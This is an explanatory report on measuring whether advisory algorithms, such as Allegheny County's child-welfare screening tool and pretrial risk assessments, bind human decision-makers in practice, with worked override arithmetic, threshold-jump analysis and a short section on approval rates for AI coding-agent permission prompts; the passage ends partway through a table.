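# Measuring whether an advisory algorithm has become binding in practice

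## What it means for advice to bind, and why agreement does not show it

An advisory algorithm is a program that supplies a score or recommendation for a decision that a person makes and signs. Judges consult such programs before releasing or detaining a defendant, child-welfare agencies before investigating a family, hospitals before making a diagnosis, and firms before deciding on a loan. The programs are formally advisory because the rules allow the person to depart from their advice, and courts and regulators tend to treat that freedom as a safeguard.

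Advice becomes binding in practice when staff follow the tool even in cases where they have good reason, and formal power, to depart from it. This can happen without any change in the rules. An agency that wants to know whether it has happened usually starts with the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the tool's recommendation. The remaining decisions are overrides. The agreement rate can be high because people check each case and find that a good tool is right nearly every time, in which case their agreement is warranted. It can also be high because people have stopped checking and show deference, which means following the tool without weighing the case, whether or not the tool is right.

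### The Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Call screeners at its Department of Human Services (DHS) decide whether to send an investigator to the family ("screen in") or close the report without sending one ("screen out"). Since August 2016, they have had a predictive model to help them. Its purpose, according to the DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, is to "support, not replace, professional judgment."

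State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). Screeners have discretion only over reports of a risk of harm, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's substance use, which made up about 82% of referrals once the tool was in place. Whether the tool binds screeners can therefore be tested only on these referrals.

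*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the design report for the tool's second version, lists child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioral-health and birth records as inputs, along with the allegations in the call. The model uses these to estimate the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. The tool converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20, with 5% of referrals at each score, so a 20 marks the 5% with the highest estimated probability. When a call concerns several children, the highest of their scores counts.

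A score becomes a recommendation only when a rule attaches an action to it, and a threshold is the score at which the label, default or recommendation changes. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) describes the rules then in force. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software preselects "screen in." If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects "screen out." These defaults take effect unless someone changes them. Supervisors may override them, and the county reports that they regularly do. For all other calls, the screener sees the score but gets no recommendation. The investigator who later visits the family never sees the score, so any direct effect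 it has on decision-makers ends at intake.

The thresholds have changed over the years, and an auditor has to know which ones applied when. In 2019, according to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the high-risk default covered referrals with a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger, and the low-risk recommendation covered referrals with a score below 11 where every child was at least 12. The high-risk rule applied to 24% of referrals and the low-risk rule to 4%. The other 72% came with no recommendation, so no agreement rate can be calculated for them. A supervisor had to give a written justification to override the high-risk default.

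In the first version of the tool, a score of 18 or more on the part of the model that predicted removal produced a blunter label, "mandatory screen-in," and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). Yet supervisors overrode about a quarter of these cases, according to a 2018 study that the county summarises. The wording on the screen is therefore poor evidence of whether the tool binds.

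### Pretrial risk assessment

The other setting researchers have studied at length is the decision, soon after an arrest, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The tools predict whether the defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again. One of the best known in the United States, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine factors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring.

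Such a model yields a probability, and someone has to divide the probabilities into categories like "low" and "high" risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that this is a choice of values, because lowering the cut-off misses fewer people who go on to offend but labels more people dangerous who would have done nothing. The tool or a local rule then ties a recommendation to the category, such as release without bail, and the judge decides. The judge may know things the model does not, because it works only from recorded characteristics. The predictions are also far from certain. A review of six pretrial instruments found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is a perfect ranking of defendants by risk. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come to court, and these missing outcomes make it hard in almost every study to say how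 often a tool, or a judge, was right.

### Binding as a claim about other advice

Whether advice binds a screener depends on what she would have decided had the advice been different. On a given call, the default could be "screen in" or "screen out." Leaving aside a screener who would do the opposite of whatever the default is, she would investigate under either default, close the report under either, or follow whichever default she was given. The record shows only what she decided under the default she had. If the default was "screen in" and she screened in, the record is equally consistent with her investigating regardless of the default and with her decision depending on it.

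When a call is vague, an advisory score is meant to help tip the decision. The worrying cases are those in which the decision changes with the advice even though the facts plainly support one answer. For example, a caller gives a detailed and credible account that there is no danger, but the default is "screen in," and the screener sends an investigator whom she would not have sent if the default had been "screen out." Advice is binding in practice when this happens routinely.

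Agreement, influence and responsiveness are different quantities. Agreement is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, which can be calculated from the case files. Influence is how far decisions differ from those the same people would have made without the tool, or with different advice. Responsiveness is the degree to which people depart from the tool's advice when the facts of the case show it to be wrong.

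A little arithmetic shows how loosely agreement and influence hang together. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. Where the two already coincide the quantity has no meaning. Call this probability γ, and let m be the share of cases in which the person's own judgment matches the tool anyway. If people keep their own judgment wherever it matches, then

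agreement = m + (1 − m) × γ.

Suppose staff in one agency would reach the tool's answer unaided in 90% of cases and defer to it in 60% of the rest. They agree with the tool in 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 96% of cases, and the tool has changed 6% of decisions. Staff in another agency would reach the tool's answer unaided in only 60% of cases but defer to it in 90% of the rest. They also agree with the tool in 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 96% of cases, but it has changed 36% of decisions. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show how often a tool changes decisions.

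They differ in m, and knowing m requires the person's judgment from before the advice arrived. Laboratory researchers ask for it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. In 20 of them, participants decided first, then saw the advice, then could revise their decision. Few workplaces record this first judgment. The review also warns that neither the agreement rate nor the rate at which people switch after seeing advice shows whether they were right to agree or to switch.

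Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first randomized field trial of a pretrial tool, the PSA, judges who received its recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. Judges may have made much of that 70% of decisions the same way without the recommendation. A tool's influence can also vary with the score it gives. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle.

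Measuring responsiveness also requires deciding what counts as a wrong recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where people could in principle find out the truth, such as whether a tumour is present, from prognostic ones, which concern the future. A hotline score is a forecast, and a child with a score of 20 who never leaves home does not prove it mistaken, just as a dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain. For such tools it makes more sense to call a recommendation wrong when a competent reviewer, with the information available at the time, would have rejected it. The score may still be sound because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, it measures only one of several considerations. Others include recent investigations and what the caller said. If an investigator looked into the same incident last week, sending another may be pointless however high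 the risk.

People can fail to respond in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and overlook or discount information that contradicts it. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide its errors into omissions, as when a screener lets a dangerous call go because the tool did not flag it, and commissions, as when she orders an investigation on a mistaken flag despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it err, even when it remains more accurate than one's own judgment. The research they review links automation bias to complex tasks and time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted labelling task, in which people were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correction took extra work.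 A rule that demands a written justification for each override adds such work, so an office may defer heavily to a tool even if no one there overrates it.

### Two readings of warranted agreement

Warranted agreement here means agreeing with a tool that is right, when the person would have departed from it had the case shown it to be wrong. This definition is based on the person's decision process. Many people who defend advisory tools judge agreement by its results instead, and consider it warranted if following the tool leads to better decisions than the person would have made alone.

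The nearest published distinction comes from Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which criticises outcome-graded reliance, the view that a person relies on AI appropriately by accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If two loan applications have identical records and receive the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, then under outcome grading it was appropriate to follow the advice in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which it is appropriate to accept the advice whenever one should expect the AI to do better than the person. If the person has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, an unsure person does well to accept, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

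This repairs the reading by result, but that reading still differs from the reading by process, because a person can satisfy it without opening the file. Fok and Weld accept that a good track record alone may justify deferring to an algorithm, even without information about the particular case. They add that a person who defers on that basis can never help the pair outperform the better of the person and the algorithm working alone.

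Suppose staff would make 150 errors in 1,000 cases working alone, and 50 if they followed the tool blindly. Their agreement with the tool is warranted by its results, since it spares 100 people a wrong decision, but the way they reach it is plain deference. Anyone who cares mainly about the people affected will be inclined to judge the agreement by its results, and it would be perverse to prefer 150 errors for the sake of independence.

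Still, the result does not settle whether the advice binds, because an accurate tool can bind its users as tightly as a poor one. Blind followers also let through all 50 errors, including those that a minute with the file would have caught. Their good record depends on the tool. If a database starts feeding it false zeros, or the population changes, their errors rise with the tool's, and nobody on the spot is in a position to notice. The process reading is therefore the one that matters for binding, though it is harder to test because it concerns what people would do in cases that may be rare. Good process does not guarantee good results either, since someone can weigh every case with care and still depart from the tool at the wrong moments.

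### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Two offices each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases with the same tool. The tool is wrong in 50 cases in each office, and for this example we know which. Staff in each office override 40 recommendations. In Office A they override only wrong ones. In Office B management has set an override quota to prove that humans are in charge, and staff meet it by overriding at random.

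Since 5% of recommendations are wrong, about 2 of Office B's 40 overrides will fall on a wrong one by chance. The other 38 will turn a correct decision into an error, and the office will still follow 48 wrong recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 40 | about 2 |
| Overrides of right recommendations | 0 | about 38 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 | about 48 |
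| Errors in final decisions | 10 | about 86 |
| Agreement rate | 96% | 96% |

For yes-or-no decisions, if the tool is wrong W times and staff override it k times, with c of those overrides correcting wrong recommendations, the final number of errors is W + k − 2c. With W = 50 and k = 40, that number can be anywhere from 10 to 90 at the same agreement rate. Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. Office B would have made fewer errors, 50, if it had accepted every recommendation.

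The offices differ clearly when override rates are split by whether the tool was right. Staff in Office A override 80% of wrong recommendations and none of the right ones. Staff in Office B override 4% of recommendations whether they are right or wrong, as one would expect from people who are not looking at the case. Their overrides appear in the statistics, but they followed the tool in 48 of the 50 cases where it was wrong. To compute these rates, an auditor must know which recommendations were wrong, and the agency's ordinary records seldom include that information.

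Real people fall somewhere between the two offices. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting AI advice that was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials: 20.8% when it was correct and 9.7% when it was incorrect. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, which means they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. Even if every rejection of incorrect advice led to the right answer, they would have erred in about 36% of trials, compared with 25% if they had always followed the advice.

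The way the advice was presented changed how often people followed it but hardly changed how well they judged when to follow it. Under one version, participants followed 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of incorrect advice; under another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. A manager who tracked only the agreement rate would have seen it rise with the second version, and could have concluded either that the change improved people's judgment or that it made them more deferential.

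## Counting overrides

An audit usually has to start with the agreement rate, because the files already hold the recommendation and the decision, but the rate can't show whether anyone weighed the case. Careful counting can still show in which cases, and for which people, the tool might be binding, and it can rule this out where staff plainly depart from the advice. The auditor defines an override, removes the cases in which nobody had a choice, and splits the rest by the direction of the advice, the score, the decision-maker and the month.

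### Settling what counts

Counting overrides means comparing the recommendation with the final decision, but both can be hard to identify in practice. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 people booked into jail in a large county in the southeastern United States in 2017 and 2018. The county used the PSA, whose scores feed a locally designed matrix of supervision levels and release conditions. The matrix has no option to detain, but pretrial services officers, who make the recommendation to the judge, could recommend detention themselves. They did so for 78% of the sample, including 45% of the people with the lowest score for violent re-arrest. A judge who released one of those people overrode the officer, but may have been closer to the tool than the officer was. Anyone auditing the tool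 therefore needs separate columns for its output and the officer's recommendation.

More than one person can shape the final decision too. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), call screeners began recommending a decision to their supervisor when the tool was introduced, and the supervisor made the final decision. If a screener departs from the default and the supervisor restores it, the final record shows agreement. An auditor who keeps records of both steps can see whether the pressure to agree comes from the software or from the supervisor.

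Some advice can't be overridden. New York City's Release Assessment, which estimates whether a defendant will return to court, makes one of three recommendations: release on recognizance (without bail or supervision), "consider all options," or no release on recognizance. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) leaves "consider all options" out of its agreement rates because any decision is compatible with it.

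In this report, a departure from the recommendation in either direction counts as an override. Bechtel and colleagues call a decision harsher than the recommendation an override and a milder one an "underride," so anyone comparing published rates has to check which definition each study uses.

### Choosing the denominator

The override rate should cover only cases in which the person could lawfully and practically have decided either way. In Allegheny, 21% of referrals in 2017 were abuse reports that staff must investigate by law, so staff "agree" with any advice to investigate them. The county reports that staff followed the "screen in" default in 61% of the referrals that carried it. If an office with the same habits also counted compulsory investigations, and these made up 21% of the total, its agreement rate would rise to 0.79 × 61% + 21% = 69%, though staff deferred to the algorithm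 no more than before.

A lack of capacity can also remove a choice. If a tool recommends supervised release and the programme has no places, a judge who sets bail has departed from the advice without necessarily disagreeing with it. If no investigator is free, a screener may close a report she wanted to send on. Agencies seldom record these shortages in the case file, so the auditor may need staffing rosters or programme waiting lists to identify the days when they occurred. Reporting the override rate both with and without those days is useful, because staff may also use a shortage as an excuse.

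The denominator of an override rate can leave out many cases for ordinary reasons. In their study of New York arraignments from 2021 to 2023, Goh and colleagues excluded cases that ended at arraignment, non-criminal charges, defendants under 18 and people without a recommendation. The data also lacked people whom the police had sent home with a ticket to appear later, because the agency that runs the assessment interviews only those held before arraignment. In 2022, the police released 24% of people charged with misdemeanors or the lowest class of felony this way. The remaining 251,917 cases therefore provide little evidence of how judges treat people the police considered safe to send home.

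State law also affects the New York figures. Judges may set bail in virtually all violent felony cases, but the bail reform law rules it out for many lesser charges. Judges followed 83% of recommendations for release on recognizance in misdemeanor cases and only 30% in violent felony cases. Some of that difference may reflect the options judges had rather than their opinion of the tool, so an auditor should compare cases in which judges had the same options.

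### Splitting by direction

A pooled rate can hide the fact that a tool binds in only one direction. The southeastern county's judges agreed with 53% of recommendations overall, which looks like indifference, but their agreement rate varied with what the officers had recommended.

| Recommendation | Cases | Followed | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 6,619 | 2,984 | 3,635 | 55% |
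| Release | 1,867 | 1,515 | 352 | 19% |
| All | 8,486 | 4,499 | 3,987 | 47% |

Judges rejected most recommendations to detain and accepted most recommendations to release. The pooled override rate is close to the override rate for detention recommendations only because officers recommended detention so often. If officers had recommended detention for 22% of people instead of 78%, and judges had overridden each type of recommendation at the same rate as before, the pooled override rate would have been about 27%.

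In New York the imbalance is reversed. For violent felonies, judges overrode 70% of recommendations to release on recognizance and 4% of recommendations against it. The 96% agreement with recommendations against release is compatible with a tool that binds only when it advises the harsher course, which is the kind that should worry defendants most. But these judges released only 25% of all violent felony defendants on recognizance, so their decisions would probably have matched most of the advice against release even if they had ignored the assessment.

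One useful measure is the gap between the share of people released when the advice was to release and the share released when the advice was against it. In New York's violent felony cases the gap is 30% − 4% = 26 percentage points, and in the southeastern county it is 81% − 55%, also 26. A gap near zero means that decisions hardly vary with the advice, which makes widespread binding very unlikely. A large gap is weaker evidence of binding, because the advice and the judge's decision are both based on the defendant's record and would often match even if the judge hadn't seen the advice.

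### Splitting by score

If people are weighing the cases, they should override the tool more often on borderline scores than on extreme ones, because its predictions are least certain for borderline cases. In the Allegheny evaluation, which covered the tool's first version, staff screened in 61% of reports in the band labelled "mandatory," 47% in the high band, 42% in the medium band, 31% in the low band and 23% of those without a score. The screen-in rate rose with the score, but nothing in the pattern suggests that the "mandatory" label determined the decision, since staff screened out 39% of the reports it covered.

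The county drew two different conclusions from this. It blamed a "considerable lack of concurrence" for limiting the tool's effect on consistency, and said it would work with screeners to understand their decisions. It also credited "workers' willingness to use their own discretion" for the near absence of adverse effects. The figure alone doesn't show which reading is correct, because nobody had checked whether the 39% were the right reports to close.

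The 61% figure covers December 2016 to November 2018 and should not be applied to later periods, because the county replaced the first version of the tool that November and has since changed which scores and ages trigger a default. It also differs from the rate in the study mentioned earlier, in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory cases. Two counts of the same tool can differ because they cover different months or count different units, such as children, calls or families, so an audit should state the period and the unit next to the rate.

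Splitting by score can also explain patterns that look odd in a pooled table. In the southeastern county, judges followed 65% of recommendations for people with a violence score of 1, the lowest, 43% for those with a score of 2, and 66% for those with a score of 5 out of 6. Agreement fell between scores 1 and 2 because the share of people officers recommended detaining rose from 45% to 81%, while the share judges detained rose only from 22% to 33%. The drop does not necessarily mean that judges distrust the tool in the lower middle of its range.

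Override rates should be broken down by charge as well as score where the rule uses both. In the New York assessment, the recommendation for a borderline score (12 to 18) depends on whether the charge is a violent felony, a nonviolent felony or a misdemeanor. A judge can therefore override the recommendation without disputing the score. Among people charged with violent felonies and recommended for release, judges followed the recommendation for 48% of those charged with assault and 11% of those charged with firearm or weapons offences. Whatever the reason, the tool is not binding judges in the firearm and weapons cases.

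### Splitting by decision-maker

Suppose 20 screeners handle 100 cases each and the office overrides 5% of recommendations. Each screener could be overriding about five times, or two could be overriding 50 times each while the other 18 never do. The tool may bind nobody if the overrides are spread evenly, but nearly everybody if two people make them all. Some spread is expected by chance. If every screener had the same 5% tendency, about 19 of the 20 would make between one and nine overrides, so a screener with 50, or a large group with none, needs another explanation.

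Judges in real courts differ far more than that. In the RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) measured how often each judge followed a pretrial tool's recommendations to release defendants. They then looked for characteristics that predicted a judge's rate, and compared outcomes for defendants assigned to judges with high and low rates.

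Fifteen percent of the judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. When judges departed from the advice, they were often giving more weight than the tool did to factors such as criminal history and the grade of the charge. The area a judge represented and the judge's previous occupation and age also helped predict how often the judge followed release recommendations. But half of the variation between judges was unrelated to any characteristic the researchers could observe.

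Judges with high rates of following the tool's advice released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low rates, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the advice more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that judges with low rates could release more people without affecting public safety by following the tool more often. This assumes that the two groups of judges saw similar defendants, and that judges persuaded to follow the tool would get the same results as those who already do.

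The spread is strong evidence that the tool did not bind these judges as a group, but much weaker evidence about the 22% who followed it most. A judge who releases nearly everybody will have a high rate of following release recommendations without ever reading them. To distinguish such a judge from one who defers to the tool, the auditor has to compare their decisions when it advises detention. The gap between a judge's release rates under the two recommendations is zero if the judge releases 90% of people whatever the advice, and 80 points if the judge releases 90% when advised to release and 10% when advised to detain.

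In New York, Bronx judges followed 72% of recommendations to release nonviolent felony defendants on recognizance, while judges in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed between 39% and 43%. But Bronx judges followed only 67% of recommendations against release, compared with 91% to 97% in the other three boroughs. The gap in release rates between defendants recommended for release and those recommended against it was therefore 39 points in the Bronx and 30 to 40 points in the other three. This suggests that Bronx judges differ mainly in releasing more people, rather than in deferring more to the recommendations.

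Splitting overrides by person quickly leaves too few cases for each one. The Allegheny evaluators found only 11 call screeners who had handled a substantial number of referrals both before and after the tool arrived. They found no improvement in consistency, but warned that they could have detected only very large shifts. An office of that size may have to pool several months of data before individual rates are informative.

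### Splitting by month

A yearly average can hide a gradual change in the rate. Across New York, agreement with recommendations to release fell only slightly between 2021 and 2023, by 1 to 4 percentage points depending on the type of charge. In Queens it fell from 38% to 27% for violent felonies, from 50% to 40% for nonviolent felonies and from 86% to 78% for misdemeanors. Because agreement fell for all three types, a shift from misdemeanors towards felonies can't explain the decline. The mix of charges within each type may still have changed, and in 2022 the state amended the factors judges must consider.

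The auditor should mark on the timeline every change to the model, thresholds, on-screen wording, law and staff. Monthly rates are noisy in a small office, so quarterly rates or a moving average will often be more useful.

### Grading overrides

None of these splits shows whether an override was right. Hospitals have the same problem with medication alerts. Prescribing software warns a doctor when an order looks unsafe, for instance because the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug or already takes another drug that interacts with it. Dismissing the warning may be dangerous, or it may be sensible, such as when the recorded allergy was only an upset stomach ten years ago. To judge this, reviewers can read the patient's chart and grade each override as appropriate or not.

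Two hypothetical wards each dismiss 900 of 1,000 alerts. Reviewers grade 95% of the dismissals as appropriate in Ward A and 60% in Ward B. The override rate is 90% in both, but Ward A has wrongly dismissed 45 alerts and Ward B 360. Ward A mostly needs better alerts, while Ward B needs to find out why its doctors dismiss warnings they should heed.

To learn whether advice binds, reviewers also have to grade recommendations that people *followed*. Suppose a hotline's staff override 40 of 1,000 recommendations and reviewers find that all 40 overrides were justified. That sounds excellent. The reviewers then read a random 200 of the 960 cases in which staff followed the advice, and find 10 in which a competent screener would have departed from it. That is 5%, or about 48 cases in the whole pile. So the facts called for an override about 88 times, and staff made one 40 times. Their responsiveness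 is

justified overrides ÷ (justified overrides + missed overrides) = 40 ÷ (40 + 48) = 45%.

The estimate is rough because the sample is small. A 95% confidence interval for the missed share runs from about 3% to 9%, which puts responsiveness between about 32% and 61%. Even 61% would be hard to guess from a file of 40 flawless overrides.

The reviewers should see only what the decision-maker could have seen at the time, and should judge the case before learning what the tool advised. Otherwise they may defer to it as well, and count its errors as correct.

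Later outcomes are a poor substitute for this kind of review. Among people in the southeastern county who were released and whose cases had closed, 17% of those released against the recommendation were rearrested before trial, compared with 7% of those released in line with it. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Bechtel and colleagues accounted for risk scores and other characteristics. This outcome is also missing for the 352 people whom judges detained against advice to release.

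Agencies can make grading easier by asking staff for their reasons when they make a decision. In *Empirical Evidence*, Zottola, Massey and colleagues (2025) advise judges to explain their overrides briefly and record them alongside the tool's predictions and the outcomes, so that a court can see whether the recommendations need changing. But if staff have to explain only their overrides, they have a reason to avoid overriding. Also asking for a sentence on each of a random sample of agreements would spread the work more evenly.

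### When the advice comes from an AI agent

The same ambiguity now arises many times a day for people who use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user to approve such actions. Each proposed action is comparable to a recommendation, and each refusal to an override.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many users are clicking through without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97% of the commands are fine, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them, and so would a user who approved 97 of every 100 at random. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the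 tendency to stop paying close attention after many requests. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the 97% approval rate, but the rate doesn't measure it.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work, although they approve nearly every command. This shows that they are able to refuse the agent. But they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, and it is much easier to have an opinion on a plan than on a line of shell code. The contrast suggests that attention varies with the request, but it doesn't show how many harmful commands get through.

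The denominator is also a problem here, because the 97% covers only the requests that still reach a person. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and about half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without asking. The count may therefore leave out the users who trust the agent most and the most routine commands. Both presumably had very high approval rates, so the 97% may understate how readily people let the agent act. Anthropic also had an interest in presenting manual approval as unreliable, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

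### Reading a low, high or falling rate

A low override rate can result from careful checking or deference, but also from people reaching the same answers without looking at the advice. Goh and colleagues warn that agreement in their data may be coincidental, since they could not tell whether judges had considered the assessment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments (2025)*, based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, reports that judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. In such cases, a judge may have decided first and then used the score as a justification.

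An auditor can conclude from a low override rate that staff followed some wrong advice if another source shows that the tool is wrong more often than staff override it. For example, if 10% of recommendations are wrong and staff override 3%, they followed wrong advice in at least 7% of cases. The figure is higher if some of the overrides rejected sound recommendations.

A high override rate shows that people are using their power to depart from the advice, at least in the cases and for the decision-makers where the rate is high. It can't show that they use that power well. It also doesn't show that the tool has no influence, since the advice may have changed the decisions that did follow it. For example, Southeastern judges detained 45% of the people for whom officers recommended detention, an override rate of 55%. If they would have detained only 30% of the same people without that recommendation,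 it still changed 15 decisions in every 100.

The override rate can fall for reasons other than growing deference, though a falling rate is the pattern people most often take as a sign of it. The model may have improved, or the agency may have moved its thresholds to where staff were already drawing the line. The cases may also have become easier. If staff override 10% of recommendations in simple cases and 40% in hard ones, and simple cases grow from half the workload to 80%, the overall rate falls from 25% to 16% without anyone changing their behaviour. An auditor can check for this by applying each month's rates for simple and hard cases to the first month's mix, and can keep turnover from distorting the trend by following the same staff over time.

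If the override rate still falls after those corrections, staff have either learned when to trust the tool or stopped checking its recommendations. They would override fewer sound recommendations in both cases, but they would begin to miss wrong ones only if they had stopped checking.

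## Looking for jumps in decisions at score thresholds

An override count compares each decision only with the advice given in that case. To learn whether the advice changed decisions, an auditor needs similar cases that came with different advice, and these can often be found on either side of a score threshold. A defendant with 13 points and a defendant with 14 may be nearly alike, yet the rules recommend release for only one of them. If judges treat the two very differently, the advice is a likely reason. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

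### How the design works

The auditor groups past cases by score and plots the share of each group that ended in a given decision, such as release. Release rates usually fall gradually as the score rises. If the advice influences decisions, the plot should also show a step at the threshold.

To measure the step, the auditor fits one line to the scores just below the threshold and another to those just above it, and extends both to the threshold. The jump is the gap between them:

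jump = lim (s → c from below) P(D = 1 | S = s) − lim (s → c from above) P(D = 1 | S = s)

The jump in release rates at a score threshold can be estimated by fitting one line to the rates below the threshold and another to the rates at or above it, then measuring the gap between the lines at the threshold. The lines account for the small drop in release rates that would have occurred from one score to the next anyway. Suppose judges release 40%, 38% and 36% of defendants with scores of 11, 12 and 13, and 24%, 22% and 20% of those with scores of 14, 15 and 16. The rates at 13 and 14 differ by 12 percentage points, but the existing trend accounts for 2 of them, so the jump at 14 is 10 points. A narrow window of scores around the threshold keeps the cases comparable but leaves fewer of them, which makes the estimate noisier.

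The jump measures the effect of the advice only if nobody manipulates scores to put cases on a preferred side of the threshold. Many scores depend on answers that an official enters. An officer who wants a defendant released could count a doubtful address as verified to bring his score below the threshold. The auditor can check for this by counting cases at each score, since manipulation leaves too many cases just on one side of the threshold and too few on the other. Counts for checklist scores are uneven even without manipulation, because some answers carry many points, so it helps to compare them with counts from before the threshold mattered.

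A jump in decisions at the threshold shows the effect of the advice alone only if nothing else that affects decisions changes there. If a high score also sends the case to a senior colleague, the jump combines the effect of the advice with the effect of the colleague. The auditor should plot age, charge, criminal record and every other recorded characteristic against the score, and look for jumps in those too.

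The usual version of the design assumes that crossing the threshold determines what happens to the person. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that predictive models in public services more often only inform a decision. In those cases, researchers use a "fuzzy" version. An auditor measuring how much advice changes decisions can still use the usual version, because the threshold does determine which recommendation appears. The fuzzy version estimates how the decisions affected people. If release rates jump by 10 percentage points at the threshold and rearrest rates by 2, each extra release led to about 0.2 extra rearrests.

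### The Kentucky bail law

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), Albright used a score threshold to study bail decisions in Kentucky. After an arrest, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and phones a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge decides within a few minutes. Albright calls the decision lenient if the defendant can leave jail without posting money, and harsh if the judge requires money or orders detention.

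The score came from twelve yes-or-no questions. According to the points table in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), a pending case added 7 points, earlier misdemeanor convictions added 2, and having no verified local address added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers told judges the level but not the score.

A state law, House Bill 463, took effect on June 8, 2011. It recommended lenient bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk, which put the threshold at 14. The score did not change. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk." Following the recommendations would have required a large change in practice, because 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate levels and judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of all cases.

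Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The court records held only the risk levels, so she rebuilt each score from its components. She also left out offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest. Otherwise the mix of people in jail would have changed at the same time as the advice.

After the law, the rate of lenient bail jumped by 12.7 percentage points at the threshold. That is a large difference between people with nearly the same score, since judges gave lenient bail to only 16% of defendants with a score of 14. But along with the recommendation, the label changed there from "moderate" to "high," and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction rose from about 40% just below the threshold to 60% just above it. A judge might well be stricter with someone who has a felony record,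 whatever the software recommends.

Albright dealt with both problems by measuring the jump at the same place before the law, when the label and the difference in felony records existed but the recommendation did not. If R is the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of the label and F the effect of the extra felony records, then

jump after the law = R + L + F = 12.7 points

jump before the law = L + F = 6.5 points

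R = 12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points.

The recommendation therefore raised the rate of lenient bail by about 40%, relative to a base of 16%. Economists call this method a difference in discontinuities. A confounder such as the felony record does not bias the estimate if it has the same effect in both periods, and Albright found that the jump in prior felony convictions was nearly identical before and after the law. The estimate is also valid only if judges gave those convictions the same weight in both periods, which cannot be tested with the court data. The estimate of the earlier jump is the weaker of the two because it is based on less than three months of cases.

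### Judges who had not heard the risk level

The law also required officers to mention the risk level in the call, whereas before June 2011 they could leave it out. Some judges therefore started hearing the label at the same time as the recommendation, so part of the 6.2 points may be due to the label.

To measure how often judges had used the risk level before, Albright examined the threshold between low and moderate risk. The label changes there too, but the recommendation doesn't, because the law recommended lenient bail on both sides.

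| Line | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (scores 13 and 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
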